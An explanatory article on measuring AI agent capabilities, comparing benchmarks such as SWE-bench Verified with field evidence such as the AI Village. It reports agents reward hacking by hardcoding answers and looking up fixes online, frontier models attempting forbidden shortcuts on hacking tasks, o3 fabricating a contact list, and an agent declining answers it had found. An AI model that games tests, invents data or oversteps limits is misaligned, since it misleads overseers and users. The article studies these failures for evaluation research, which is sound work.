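# Field evidence and benchmark results as measures of what AI agents can do

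## Two kinds of evidence about what agents can do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and takes many steps towards a goal. People can assess what an agent can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks under controlled conditions and counting how many it completes, or by watching it work on live websites, with real customers and real money. Test scores are easy to produce in large numbers, and they shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

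Field evidence and benchmark results often disagree. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task specified precisely enough for a machine to grade is also precise enough to train for, so a high score may reflect little more than practice at that sort of task. A low score may come from an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on how many requests a service accepts, or a button the agent cannot click.

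### Agents, scaffolds, benchmarks and logs

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. On each pass through the loop, the model writes a message, which often includes reasoning, and requests a tool action, such as running a command or opening a page. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result or error message to the model for the next pass. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. A task can take anywhere from a handful of passes to thousands. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which determine for themselves how to complete a task, from chatbots, which may also use tools but mainly to answer the immediate request.

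An agent's model and scaffold act together, so a test of the agent never measures the model alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agent evaluation this way. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding a missing tool, without changing the model, often raised performance by more than 10%.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule, which evaluators run the same way for every agent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Agent benchmarks add an environment to act in. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must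 repair a reported bug from a public software project. The grader, which decides whether the agent did the task, is the project's own test suite. A repair succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a second language model or a person.

The log is the full record of a run: instructions, messages, actions, tool outputs and any visible reasoning, usually with timestamps and costs. It is easy to confuse with the outcome. An agent that books flights may end its log with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome, as Anthropic defines it, is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The outcome also doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent whose software repair passes every test may have understood the fault or copied the fix from the project's version history, and the only way to find out is to read the log.

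### Where field evidence comes from

Field evidence is any observation of agents working in settings the evaluator has not scripted. Its four sources differ mainly in who arranged the observation and why.

In a staged field run, researchers have an agent attempt a long task once in an open setting to learn what it can do. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives several agents a computer each and a shared group chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app in the App Store.

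Deployment records are data on agents in ordinary use, whether or not anyone planned a test. Companies collect them continually to find faults. The records are useful because they are large in scale and show realistic use. Their weakness, which Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems, is that nobody has the right answers to grade against. A record may show that a user asked for a spreadsheet and received one, but not whether the figures were correct.

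In a randomised trial with users, researchers randomly choose which people, or which pieces of their work, get the agent, and then compare the results with and without it. This matters because people who choose to use agents probably differ from people who don't, in skill or in the kind of work they have. Software companies run a similar experiment, the A/B test, which randomly splits live users between two versions of a product and so also controls for these differences. But an A/B test between two versions of an agent cannot show whether either version is better than having no agent.

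The remaining source is the incident report, an account of something that went wrong, such as a deleted database, a mistaken refund or an unauthorised email. Such a report exists because somebody noticed the damage and wrote it up. Anthropic observes that user feedback in general is sparse, self-selected and tilted towards severe problems, and the same surely holds for incident reports. They can establish that a failure happens but not how often, since nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

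### Construct validity and external validity

A driving test uses a score to stand in for an ability. The examiner infers whether a candidate can drive from a checklist and perhaps half an hour on a route near the test centre. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the ability that people take it to measure. The driving test loses some of it when a candidate passes because an instructor drilled the local routes, or when a competent driver fails over one nervous mistake while parking. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. A candidate who drives well on dry suburban streets at noon may still be dangerous on a motorway in the rain.

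Field evidence is like the record of a year of ordinary driving. The year includes rain, motorways, tired evenings and other people's mistakes, so an insurer would rather have that record than the result of a driving test. But someone who only drives to the supermarket will also have a clean record, and two drivers with one accident each may have driven in quite different conditions. The record also omits near misses, because no examiner was in the car to note them.

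Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity for qualities, such as personality, that can't be measured directly; *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes its definition from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, stated the requirement in a call for new benchmarks: high scores should correspond to high real-world performance, and low scores to poor performance. People tend to remember only the first half, but a benchmark that capable agents fail is as defective as one that incapable agents pass.

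Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The articles date from 2024 or earlier and most do not concern agents, so these percentages may not hold for agent benchmarks in 2026.

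Adding more test items does not necessarily help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a model correctly answers a long series of legal questions, each with the relevant text attached. The result fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions when someone supplies the text". These descriptions agree on every item in the series and first differ when the model must find the current law itself, so even a thousand more items of the same kind may not distinguish them.

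The line between the two kinds of validity depends on what the evaluator claims. Kirgis and colleagues, who use "internal validity" for roughly what others call construct validity, give the example of an agent that fails a hacking task because it reached a spending limit. If the evaluator meant to measure the agent's general ability to attack computer systems, the limit makes the measurement itself invalid. If the claim covers only that model in that scaffold at that budget, the measurement is valid, but the result may not carry over to an attacker who would spend more.

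### Five levels of evaluation and a blurred border

Many evaluation designs fall between an exam question and a shop full of customers. Kapoor and colleagues arrange them in five levels and give well-known examples of each in the web version of their paper. The fourth level includes work by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks agents can complete, and by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A sandbox is a computing environment the evaluator has sealed off from the outside world.

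| Level | Examples | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | MMLU, GPQA (multiple-choice exams) | Broad coverage of knowledge | Users rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Free-form answers | Anything beyond a short exchange |
| Agent benchmarks, outcome only | SWE-bench, WebArena (tasks in a web browser) | Action over many steps | How the agent reached the result |
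| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's Time Horizon, UK AISI's transcript analysis | Causes of success and failure, including shortcuts | Anything outside the sandbox and the predefined tasks |
| Open-world evaluations | Project Vend, AI Village | Long, messy tasks and the upper limit of ability | Exact repetition and fair comparison between agents |

The order roughly follows the models' progress. Automatic methods that take little effort work well while an ability is new. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer distinguish them, and evaluators turn to more laborious methods. Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks and do not claim that a higher level is better.

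Whether an evaluation belongs on the top level depends on five dimensions. The first is openness, which is whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or stays in a sandbox. The second is length, which is whether a person would need days or weeks for the task, or only minutes or hours. The third is the number of tasks, which should be small enough for someone to inspect each closely. The fourth is human help. Besides preparing the environment, people may step in during the run when the agent meets an obstacle incidental to the ability under test. The fifth is whether results are judged by close reading of the logs or by an average score. The classification follows the overall pattern, not any single dimension.

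GDPval shows one way the border blurs. OpenAI built this benchmark from long pieces of professional work and designed it for expert reviewers to grade by hand. That brings it close to an open-world evaluation, although the experts judge the finished product and not the log. But people often quote results from GDPval-AA, a version by the firm Artificial Analysis in which a language model does the grading. Even if the tasks are the same, this change of grader is enough to make it work much like an outcome-only agent benchmark, which is two levels down.

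Claude Plays Pokemon is a borderline case of an open-world evaluation. In February 2025 Anthropic broadcast a Claude model playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model got stuck in one part of the game for about 80 hours, whereas most children finish the whole game in around 25. The game ran in a sandbox, so the experiment doesn't meet the criterion of openness. Kapoor and colleagues still count it as an open-world evaluation because it was one very long task that observers judged qualitatively. They also cite human intervention during the run, but their own survey of past evaluations lists the human role as set-up only. The other reasons are probably enough to support the classification.

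"Open-world" and "field" are therefore different labels. The Pokémon run is an open-world evaluation but not field evidence, since the agent wasn't working with a live service or customer. A company's usage data are field evidence, but they are not an evaluation on their own. Anthropic's use of agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser is somewhere in between, because the setting was real but the aim was to fix the browser rather than to test the agent. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an open-world evaluation only if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

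### Four claims that need different evidence

The claim "agents can now do bookkeeping" might mean at least four things, and excellent evidence for one can be useless for another.

The weakest claim is that an agent *can* do the task. One success supports it, provided that the agent did the work and not a human helper. An evaluator testing this claim may allow a large budget and many attempts, and may solve CAPTCHAs by hand. This is called upper-bound elicitation, which means finding the most an agent can do given ample budget and help with incidental obstacles. It is useful for early warning, since what works today under favourable conditions may soon be common. A failure is much less informative, because the agent might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

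The claim that an agent *usually* does the task is about reliability, which means how consistently it succeeds when someone repeats the same task. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k suits someone who needs a single working program and can test each attempt, while pass^k is more useful to a shop that lets the agent handle refunds. The shop also needs to know whether the test refunds resembled its own.

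To show that agent A is *better* than agent B, evaluators must test both on the same tasks, under the same conditions, and enough times to rule out luck. Benchmarks are designed for this. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. An agent tested a year later with internet access may also find solutions online that its predecessor could not have found. Even a sound ranking does not show whether A is good enough to use, since both agents may fail most of the time.

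The claim that using an agent *improves people's work* is about more than the agent. People have to write the instructions, check what comes back and repair it, and an agent that usually succeeds may still save no time if checking takes as long as doing. Evidence for the claim has to compare people who have the agent with people who don't, preferably in a randomised trial. It is tempting to build a bridge from a benchmark instead: the model scores well, so the product that contains it will do good work, so the work will be better still once a professional has reviewed it. Reynolds objects that good evidence for each step does not add up to good evidence for the whole. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two inferences and $Warr$ for "has sufficient support", he writes

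$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

An argument about "legal work" may rely on one study that tested a bare model on questions with the text supplied, and then on another that tested a search product whose output lawyers had reviewed. These studies measured different things, so their results don't connect as steps in one argument. A product's design is also no substitute for a test of the product. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because of how they were built, but a later preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A law firm that has tried such a tool on a fair sample of its own cases, with its own lawyers checking the output, may not need the benchmark score.

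## How a benchmark turns behaviour into a score, and what is lost

One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified began as a user's complaint about pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the structure of Python code. Python programmers can add type hints, notes on what kind of value a variable holds. Pyreverse ignored these hints, so a variable that started empty appeared in the diagram without a type, even if the programmer had marked it as text. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. A developer fixed the fault, and the complaint and its fix later became the task pylint-4551.

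Turning such a complaint into a published percentage takes six steps. The benchmark's builders choose the task, write its specification and build a sandbox. Evaluators then run the agent, grade its output and average the results. Every step discards something, and some of these losses raise the score while others lower it.

### Choosing the task and writing the specification

SWE-bench is built from faults that developers had already repaired in 12 public Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each repair came as a pull request, a set of code changes that a developer submits for the project's maintainers to accept ("merge") or send back. The benchmark uses the tests in the pull request to grade an agent's solution. This leaves out any work for which nobody wrote tests, such as deciding whether a feature is worth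 building. The remaining work is probably easier for an agent than software work in general. METR filtered its tasks in a similar way for a study described below, and concedes in its *Research Update* (2025) that issues with many tests may be more clearly scoped than others.

These tasks also resemble the ones used to train models. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program computes a reward and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. A coding task with a test suite is ideal for this. Kapoor and colleagues, in their work on open-world evaluations, point out that leading platforms for testing agents, such as Harbor, are also training platforms. Even if a developer keeps the test items out of training, training on similar tasks can raise the score.

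Some models have also seen the test items. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. Leaked answers raise scores, but OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the audit doesn't show how many points of a score come from memory.

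For pylint-4551, the agent gets only the user's complaint and the code from before the repair. It can't see the tests or ask the user anything. The original repair included a new function, `get_annotation`, which the complaint doesn't mention but the tests import by name. An agent might solve the user's problem with a function of another name, but the tests would then stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

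A task from the mathematics library SymPy has a different fault. The original pull request fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the specification describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two. A developer on the project could have read the surrounding discussion or asked a colleague, but the specification leaves out that context, which lowers the score.

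### Building the sandbox and running the agent

The sandbox for a coding task holds a copy of the project from just before the repair, with matching versions of any other software it needs. It leaves out the maintainers and most of the other resources a developer would have. This lets evaluators give every agent the same conditions, but a sandbox may also contain obstacles of its own.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for such obstacles in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. A language model then searched the logs from three of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample of what it flagged. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing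 browser, a missing file or an unavailable software library. CAPTCHAs and request limits are also barriers of this kind. These barriers lower the score, but they probably cause far fewer than 40% of the failures, since agents often recover from an error and then fail for some other reason.

A sandbox can also give an agent access to the answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed. CAISI later found a few runs in which the agent had looked up a newer version of the project that already contained the fix. METR had the same problem in its 2025 study and excluded the runs in which the agent had found the human solution. Unlike a leak into training data, this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

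The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained eight cases in which agents found the official answers online. From the same logs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered a worse leak in a scaffold that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The scaffold gave the agent worked examples, and some of these were test items. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they dropped the scaffold from their results.

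Running agents costs money, which limits the tasks a benchmark can include. Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) cost about $20,000, and no benchmark could include hundreds of tasks on that scale. Benchmark builders therefore keep tasks short and budgets small, and they don't have a person help the agent during every run. For both reasons, a score tends to be lower than the best the agent could achieve.

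It is difficult to say how much lower, because extra resources don't help consistently. In 21 of the leaderboard's 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason longer left its accuracy the same or reduced it. The choice of scaffold had a more consistent effect. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. An evaluator who uses one general-purpose scaffold everywhere to be fair will therefore underestimate most of the models.

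### Grading and averaging

Grading reduces hours of work to a pass or a fail. It produces a false fail when the tests reject a working repair of pyreverse because of a function's name, and a false pass when the grader accepts a bad result. Some false passes come from reward hacking, which is passing the grader's checks without doing what the task was meant to require. On two of the leaderboard's science benchmarks, for instance, agents wrote plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests.

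Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it, which includes both looking up answers and reward hacking. CAISI used a language model to search its own past logs for cheating and had people confirm what it found. On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced a successful result in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. The rate was 4.8% on an internal benchmark of attacks on vulnerable software, where a few tasks had loopholes that several models found. These rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

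Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The models were from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still try. When UK AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five attempted shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But if the rates of successful cheating on ordinary coding tasks are anywhere near CAISI's figures, reward hacking explains only a small part of the false passes on those tasks. Most would have to come from agents that attempted the task and did it badly in ways the tests didn't catch.

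Averaging then gives every task the same weight and every failure a score of zero. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that declines to answer gets the same score as one that leaks the user's credit card details. Some agents on the leaderboard booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a customer would mind far more than getting no booking. The score therefore makes a reckless agent look as good as a cautious one, or better. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, agents are instructed not to guess, but some raised their accuracy by guessing. The instruction lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the right information.

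An average also leaves out cost. Two agents on a web-navigation benchmark scored within two percentage points of each other, but one agent's runs cost $171 and the other's cost $1,577. Readers also can't see how much results vary between repeated runs of the same task unless the evaluator reports it separately.

### Working back from the score to the true rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of the tasks. The grader rejects a share $n$ of the good results, which is the false-fail rate, and accepts a share $f$ of the bad ones, which is the false-pass rate. The score $s$ is then

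$$s = p(1-n) + (1-p)f.$$

The first term counts good results that pass and the second counts bad results that pass. Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{s-f}{1-n-f},$$

provided that $n+f$ is less than 1.

Suppose an agent scores 70% on 100 tasks, where $f$ is the share of bad results that pass and $n$ is the share of good results that fail. If $f = 0.4$ and $n = 0.1$, the true success rate is $(0.7 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4 - 0.1)$, or 60%. The agent did 60 tasks properly and 54 of those passed, but 16 of the 40 bad results passed too. If instead $f = 0.1$ and $n = 0.2$, the true rate is $(0.7 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1 - 0.2)$, or about 86%. In that case the grader rejected about 17 good results and passed only one or two bad ones. The same score can therefore be 10 points too high or 16 points too low, and someone has to check a sample of both passes and failures by hand to find out which.

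The results of such a check are easy to misread. In the first example, 16 of the 70 passes are bad, which is 23%, but $f$ is 40%. A reviewer who looks only at passes can calculate the 23%, but needs an estimate of how many bad results failed to calculate $f$.

Grading errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores. If $n$ and $f$ stay the same, a true improvement of 10 points raises the score by $10(1-n-f)$ points, which is 5 points in the first example and 7 in the second. The agents stay in the same order, so a leaderboard with a mediocre grader may still rank them correctly. But the ranking may be wrong if one agent is better than another at getting bad work past the grader, or knows requirements that the specification left out.

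### What reviewers made of code that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the most direct check of passes on SWE-bench Verified. METR paid four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 tasks. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025. The maintainers reviewed each pull request much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. In the main analysis, METR counted any pull request that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

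Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. This is the formula above with the maintainers as grader, a false-fail rate of 32% and no false passes. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI code as they are about human code.

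After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests. Its counts also give a rough estimate of $f$. About 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, so the adjusted true rate was about 32%. If the tests rejected no adequate repairs, $f$ was about 0.35, meaning that roughly one in three inadequate repairs passed.

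Some maintainers objected only to style or breaches of the project's conventions, which a user who just wants working software might not care about. Others found that the code broke something else or didn't fix the fault. METR tried a more lenient standard, counting a pull request as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The scores were still only about half those from the tests.

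METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which a model succeeds half the time, also depends heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. The study provides only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing, since the apparent trend fades when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

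The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. So METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code. The 24-point gap isn't a general correction either, since it was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest code, so it's unclear whether the project or the reviewer explains the difference.

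METR's 2025 study was smaller and applied a stricter standard. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge.

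Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each one up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is subjective and comes from people who didn't write the original code.

How many of those four results are false passes depends on what the score should measure. One is a false pass if the score should measure whether the agent can write the core of a program, but all four are if it should measure whether the agent can finish the job. These were mature projects with high standards, and a small company's internal tool might not need such thorough documentation. So $f$ depends on the claim people want to make from the score as well as on the test suite.

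### What OpenAI found in the failures

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the specification didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

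About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they are all practically impossible for an agent without inside knowledge, it can score no more than about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that no agent should pass.

Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the specification doesn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1, which it had presumably learned in training. This leaked answer turned a likely false fail into a pass. So $n$ differs between models, and a model that has seen more of the answers will outscore an equally capable one that has seen fewer.

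Maintainers in METR's study found only one false fail among 27 issues, but this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated, while METR's set was small and not random. OpenAI also counted faulty tasks, whereas METR counted good repairs that the tests had rejected. An agent can easily write a bad repair for a faulty task, and METR's count would not include it.

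OpenAI also competes on the benchmark it audited. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests it may have a strategic motive, since leaked answers can make rival models look better. But anyone can check the specific faults without trusting OpenAI. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function the task never mentions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and then audited it too. The best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

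Faults in SWE-bench Pro cause both false fails and false passes. False fails come from overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for a single space when the hidden test needed two. False passes come from tests that check too little, which the engineers saw as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the AI review. By the engineers' count, about 66% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scores 80% must have earned at least about 14 percentage points on broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

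### Repairing a benchmark

Defenders of benchmarks can cite these audits too. Reviewers found the errors because the tasks are fixed and public, so different people could examine and rerun the same task. Builders can then delete a bad task, loosen a test, complete a specification or close a hole in the sandbox. Nobody can rerun a day in a shop run by an agent, with the same customers, to see whether a mistake was the agent's fault.

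Auditing is also becoming easier. OpenAI says that models can now inspect tests, specifications and logs in more depth than was practical until recently. CAISI recommends such tools because people who read a few logs at random will probably miss rare kinds of cheating. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has released all its logs, so outsiders can look for problems that its own researchers missed. These developments make a good case for keeping benchmarks, and METR also regards benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

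Repairing a benchmark breaks the comparison with earlier scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a repaired version of SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 selected tasks as a more reliable test. A score of 60% on those tasks doesn't mean the same as 60% on the original set. An analyst who plots both sets of scores as one trend could mistake the removal of impossible tasks for progress by the models.

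The work needed to restore the comparison depends on the repair. If the builders only delete tasks, evaluators can recalculate old scores from the results for each task. If the builders change the tests, evaluators must regrade the code the old agents wrote, so they need to have kept it. If the builders change the specification or the sandbox, evaluators must run the old agents again, which may be impossible. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice.

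Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders audit them, but it also lets the answers leak into training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. These are less likely to leak, but outsiders would be unable to find flaws like the one with `get_annotation`.

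## Failures that appear in long, unscripted runs

An agent that attempts the pyreverse repair starts with a clean copy of the code and no memory of earlier tasks, and its mistakes disappear with the sandbox when the run ends. An agent that works for weeks on a loose goal, such as raising money for charity, rereads its own notes every day, so an error in Monday's notes carries into Friday's work. It must also decide for itself what counts as finished, because it has no test suite to pass. When it lacks a fact, such as a donor's email address, there may be nobody to ask, but a language model can always invent a plausible one.

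Suppose an agent writes something false in its notes in 2% of its sessions. If an evaluator wipes the notes after every session, each error affects only the session in which it was made. If the notes persist and nobody corrects them, the agent also works with the errors from earlier sessions. Assuming the same independent risk in each session, the chance that the notes contain at least one false entry after $n$ sessions is $1-0.98^n$, which is about 18% after 10 sessions and 87% after 100.

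### The AI Village and what its agents achieved

The AI Village has been running agents in this way, in public, since April 2025. By the end of that year it had set 16 goals for 19 models, according to its own review. Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat shared with the other agents. A goal took between 20 and 80 hours of running time. The project grew from four agents working two hours each weekday to ten working four to five hours by the last months of 2025.

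Agents in the AI Village write their own memory. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that about every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to note whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session in which the agent sees those notes. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, and the agent shortens them when they grow too long. Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that this rewriting tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. For example, a note that a file is probably the right one may lose the "probably".

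The agents did get things done. In spring 2025 they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*. In June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco for a performance of an interactive story the agents had written, short of the goal of 100. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the agents also made the slides, website and sign-up form, and recruited a host.

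Members of the public could write in the group chat during both projects, and they helped. The organisers closed the chat to the public partway through the next goal, a contest to run merchandise shops. The agents made about $200 in sales in that contest. Later the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own design, and one agent's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. The organisers still sent messages when agents strayed from a goal, although the survey by Kapoor and colleagues lists the human role in the Village as set-up only.

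Totals like these can make the work look better than it was. The experiment was supposed to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. The agents wanted 126 participants and got 39 responses. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, they discovered at the end that they had never built in the conditions they meant to compare, so the responses couldn't answer the question.

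### A contact list that never existed

The agents had to invite 100 people to an event but had no contacts. OpenAI's o3 told the others it had a list of 93 people. The list didn't exist, but the other agents agreed to rely on it, and every agent lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* quotes o3 also offering to take names from its "personal alumni Slack", a chat group for former classmates that o3 couldn't have had.

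In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suggests how o3 comes to make such claims. When o3 can't find a piece of information, it often writes a plausible placeholder. For example, it made up a name and a password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account. After o3 rewrites its memory a few times, the remark that the data are fake may be gone, and o3 then treats them as real. Tekofsky compared the models in the Village and found this habit only in o3, which also claimed to have a phone.

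Once several agents have repeated a claim in the chat, each of them can mistake the repetitions for independent confirmation, although they all go back to the same source. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting because their logs recorded the search and their discussion of the document, even though those records proved only that they had searched.

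Most benchmarks run a single agent, so they can't be used to study what happens when one agent makes up a list and ten others believe it, even if they can be used to detect the fabrication.

False beliefs were still spreading among agents in March 2026, when the organisers had 12 of them build a computer game together. A secret die roll each morning could make an agent a saboteur for the day. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 accused GPT-5 because of a pattern it claimed to see in the blank spaces of a script. The pattern was imaginary and GPT-5 was innocent, but the agents, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, voted unanimously to remove GPT-5. Because the rules invited suspicion, the episode is weaker evidence about ordinary work than the contact list was.

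### Misclicks recorded as software faults

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in the merchandise contest unable to list a product because it kept missing the buttons. It recorded each failure in its memory as a fault in the website, so it blamed the website for later misclicks too. It eventually published a plea for help from "a trapped AI", and its reports of faults led other agents to doubt their own computers.

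The organisers gave Gemini a rule to assume operator error first, and its performance improved while the rule was at the top of its memory. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that the rule's meaning changed over many rewrites of that memory until the rule was gone, while the error it was meant to correct remained. Gemini then went back to seeing bugs everywhere, and in a games contest in August 2025 it gave up on most of the 19 or more games it tried.

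Gemini was the worst case, but other agents had the problem too. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents turned to documenting supposed bugs during a debating contest and found that 48% of those they had reported couldn't be reproduced.

Clearing the agent's memory between tasks would have hidden most of this. Gemini's misclicks would have looked like scattered failures by an agent that is poor with a mouse, and an evaluator could not have seen that earlier misclicks made Gemini quicker to give up.

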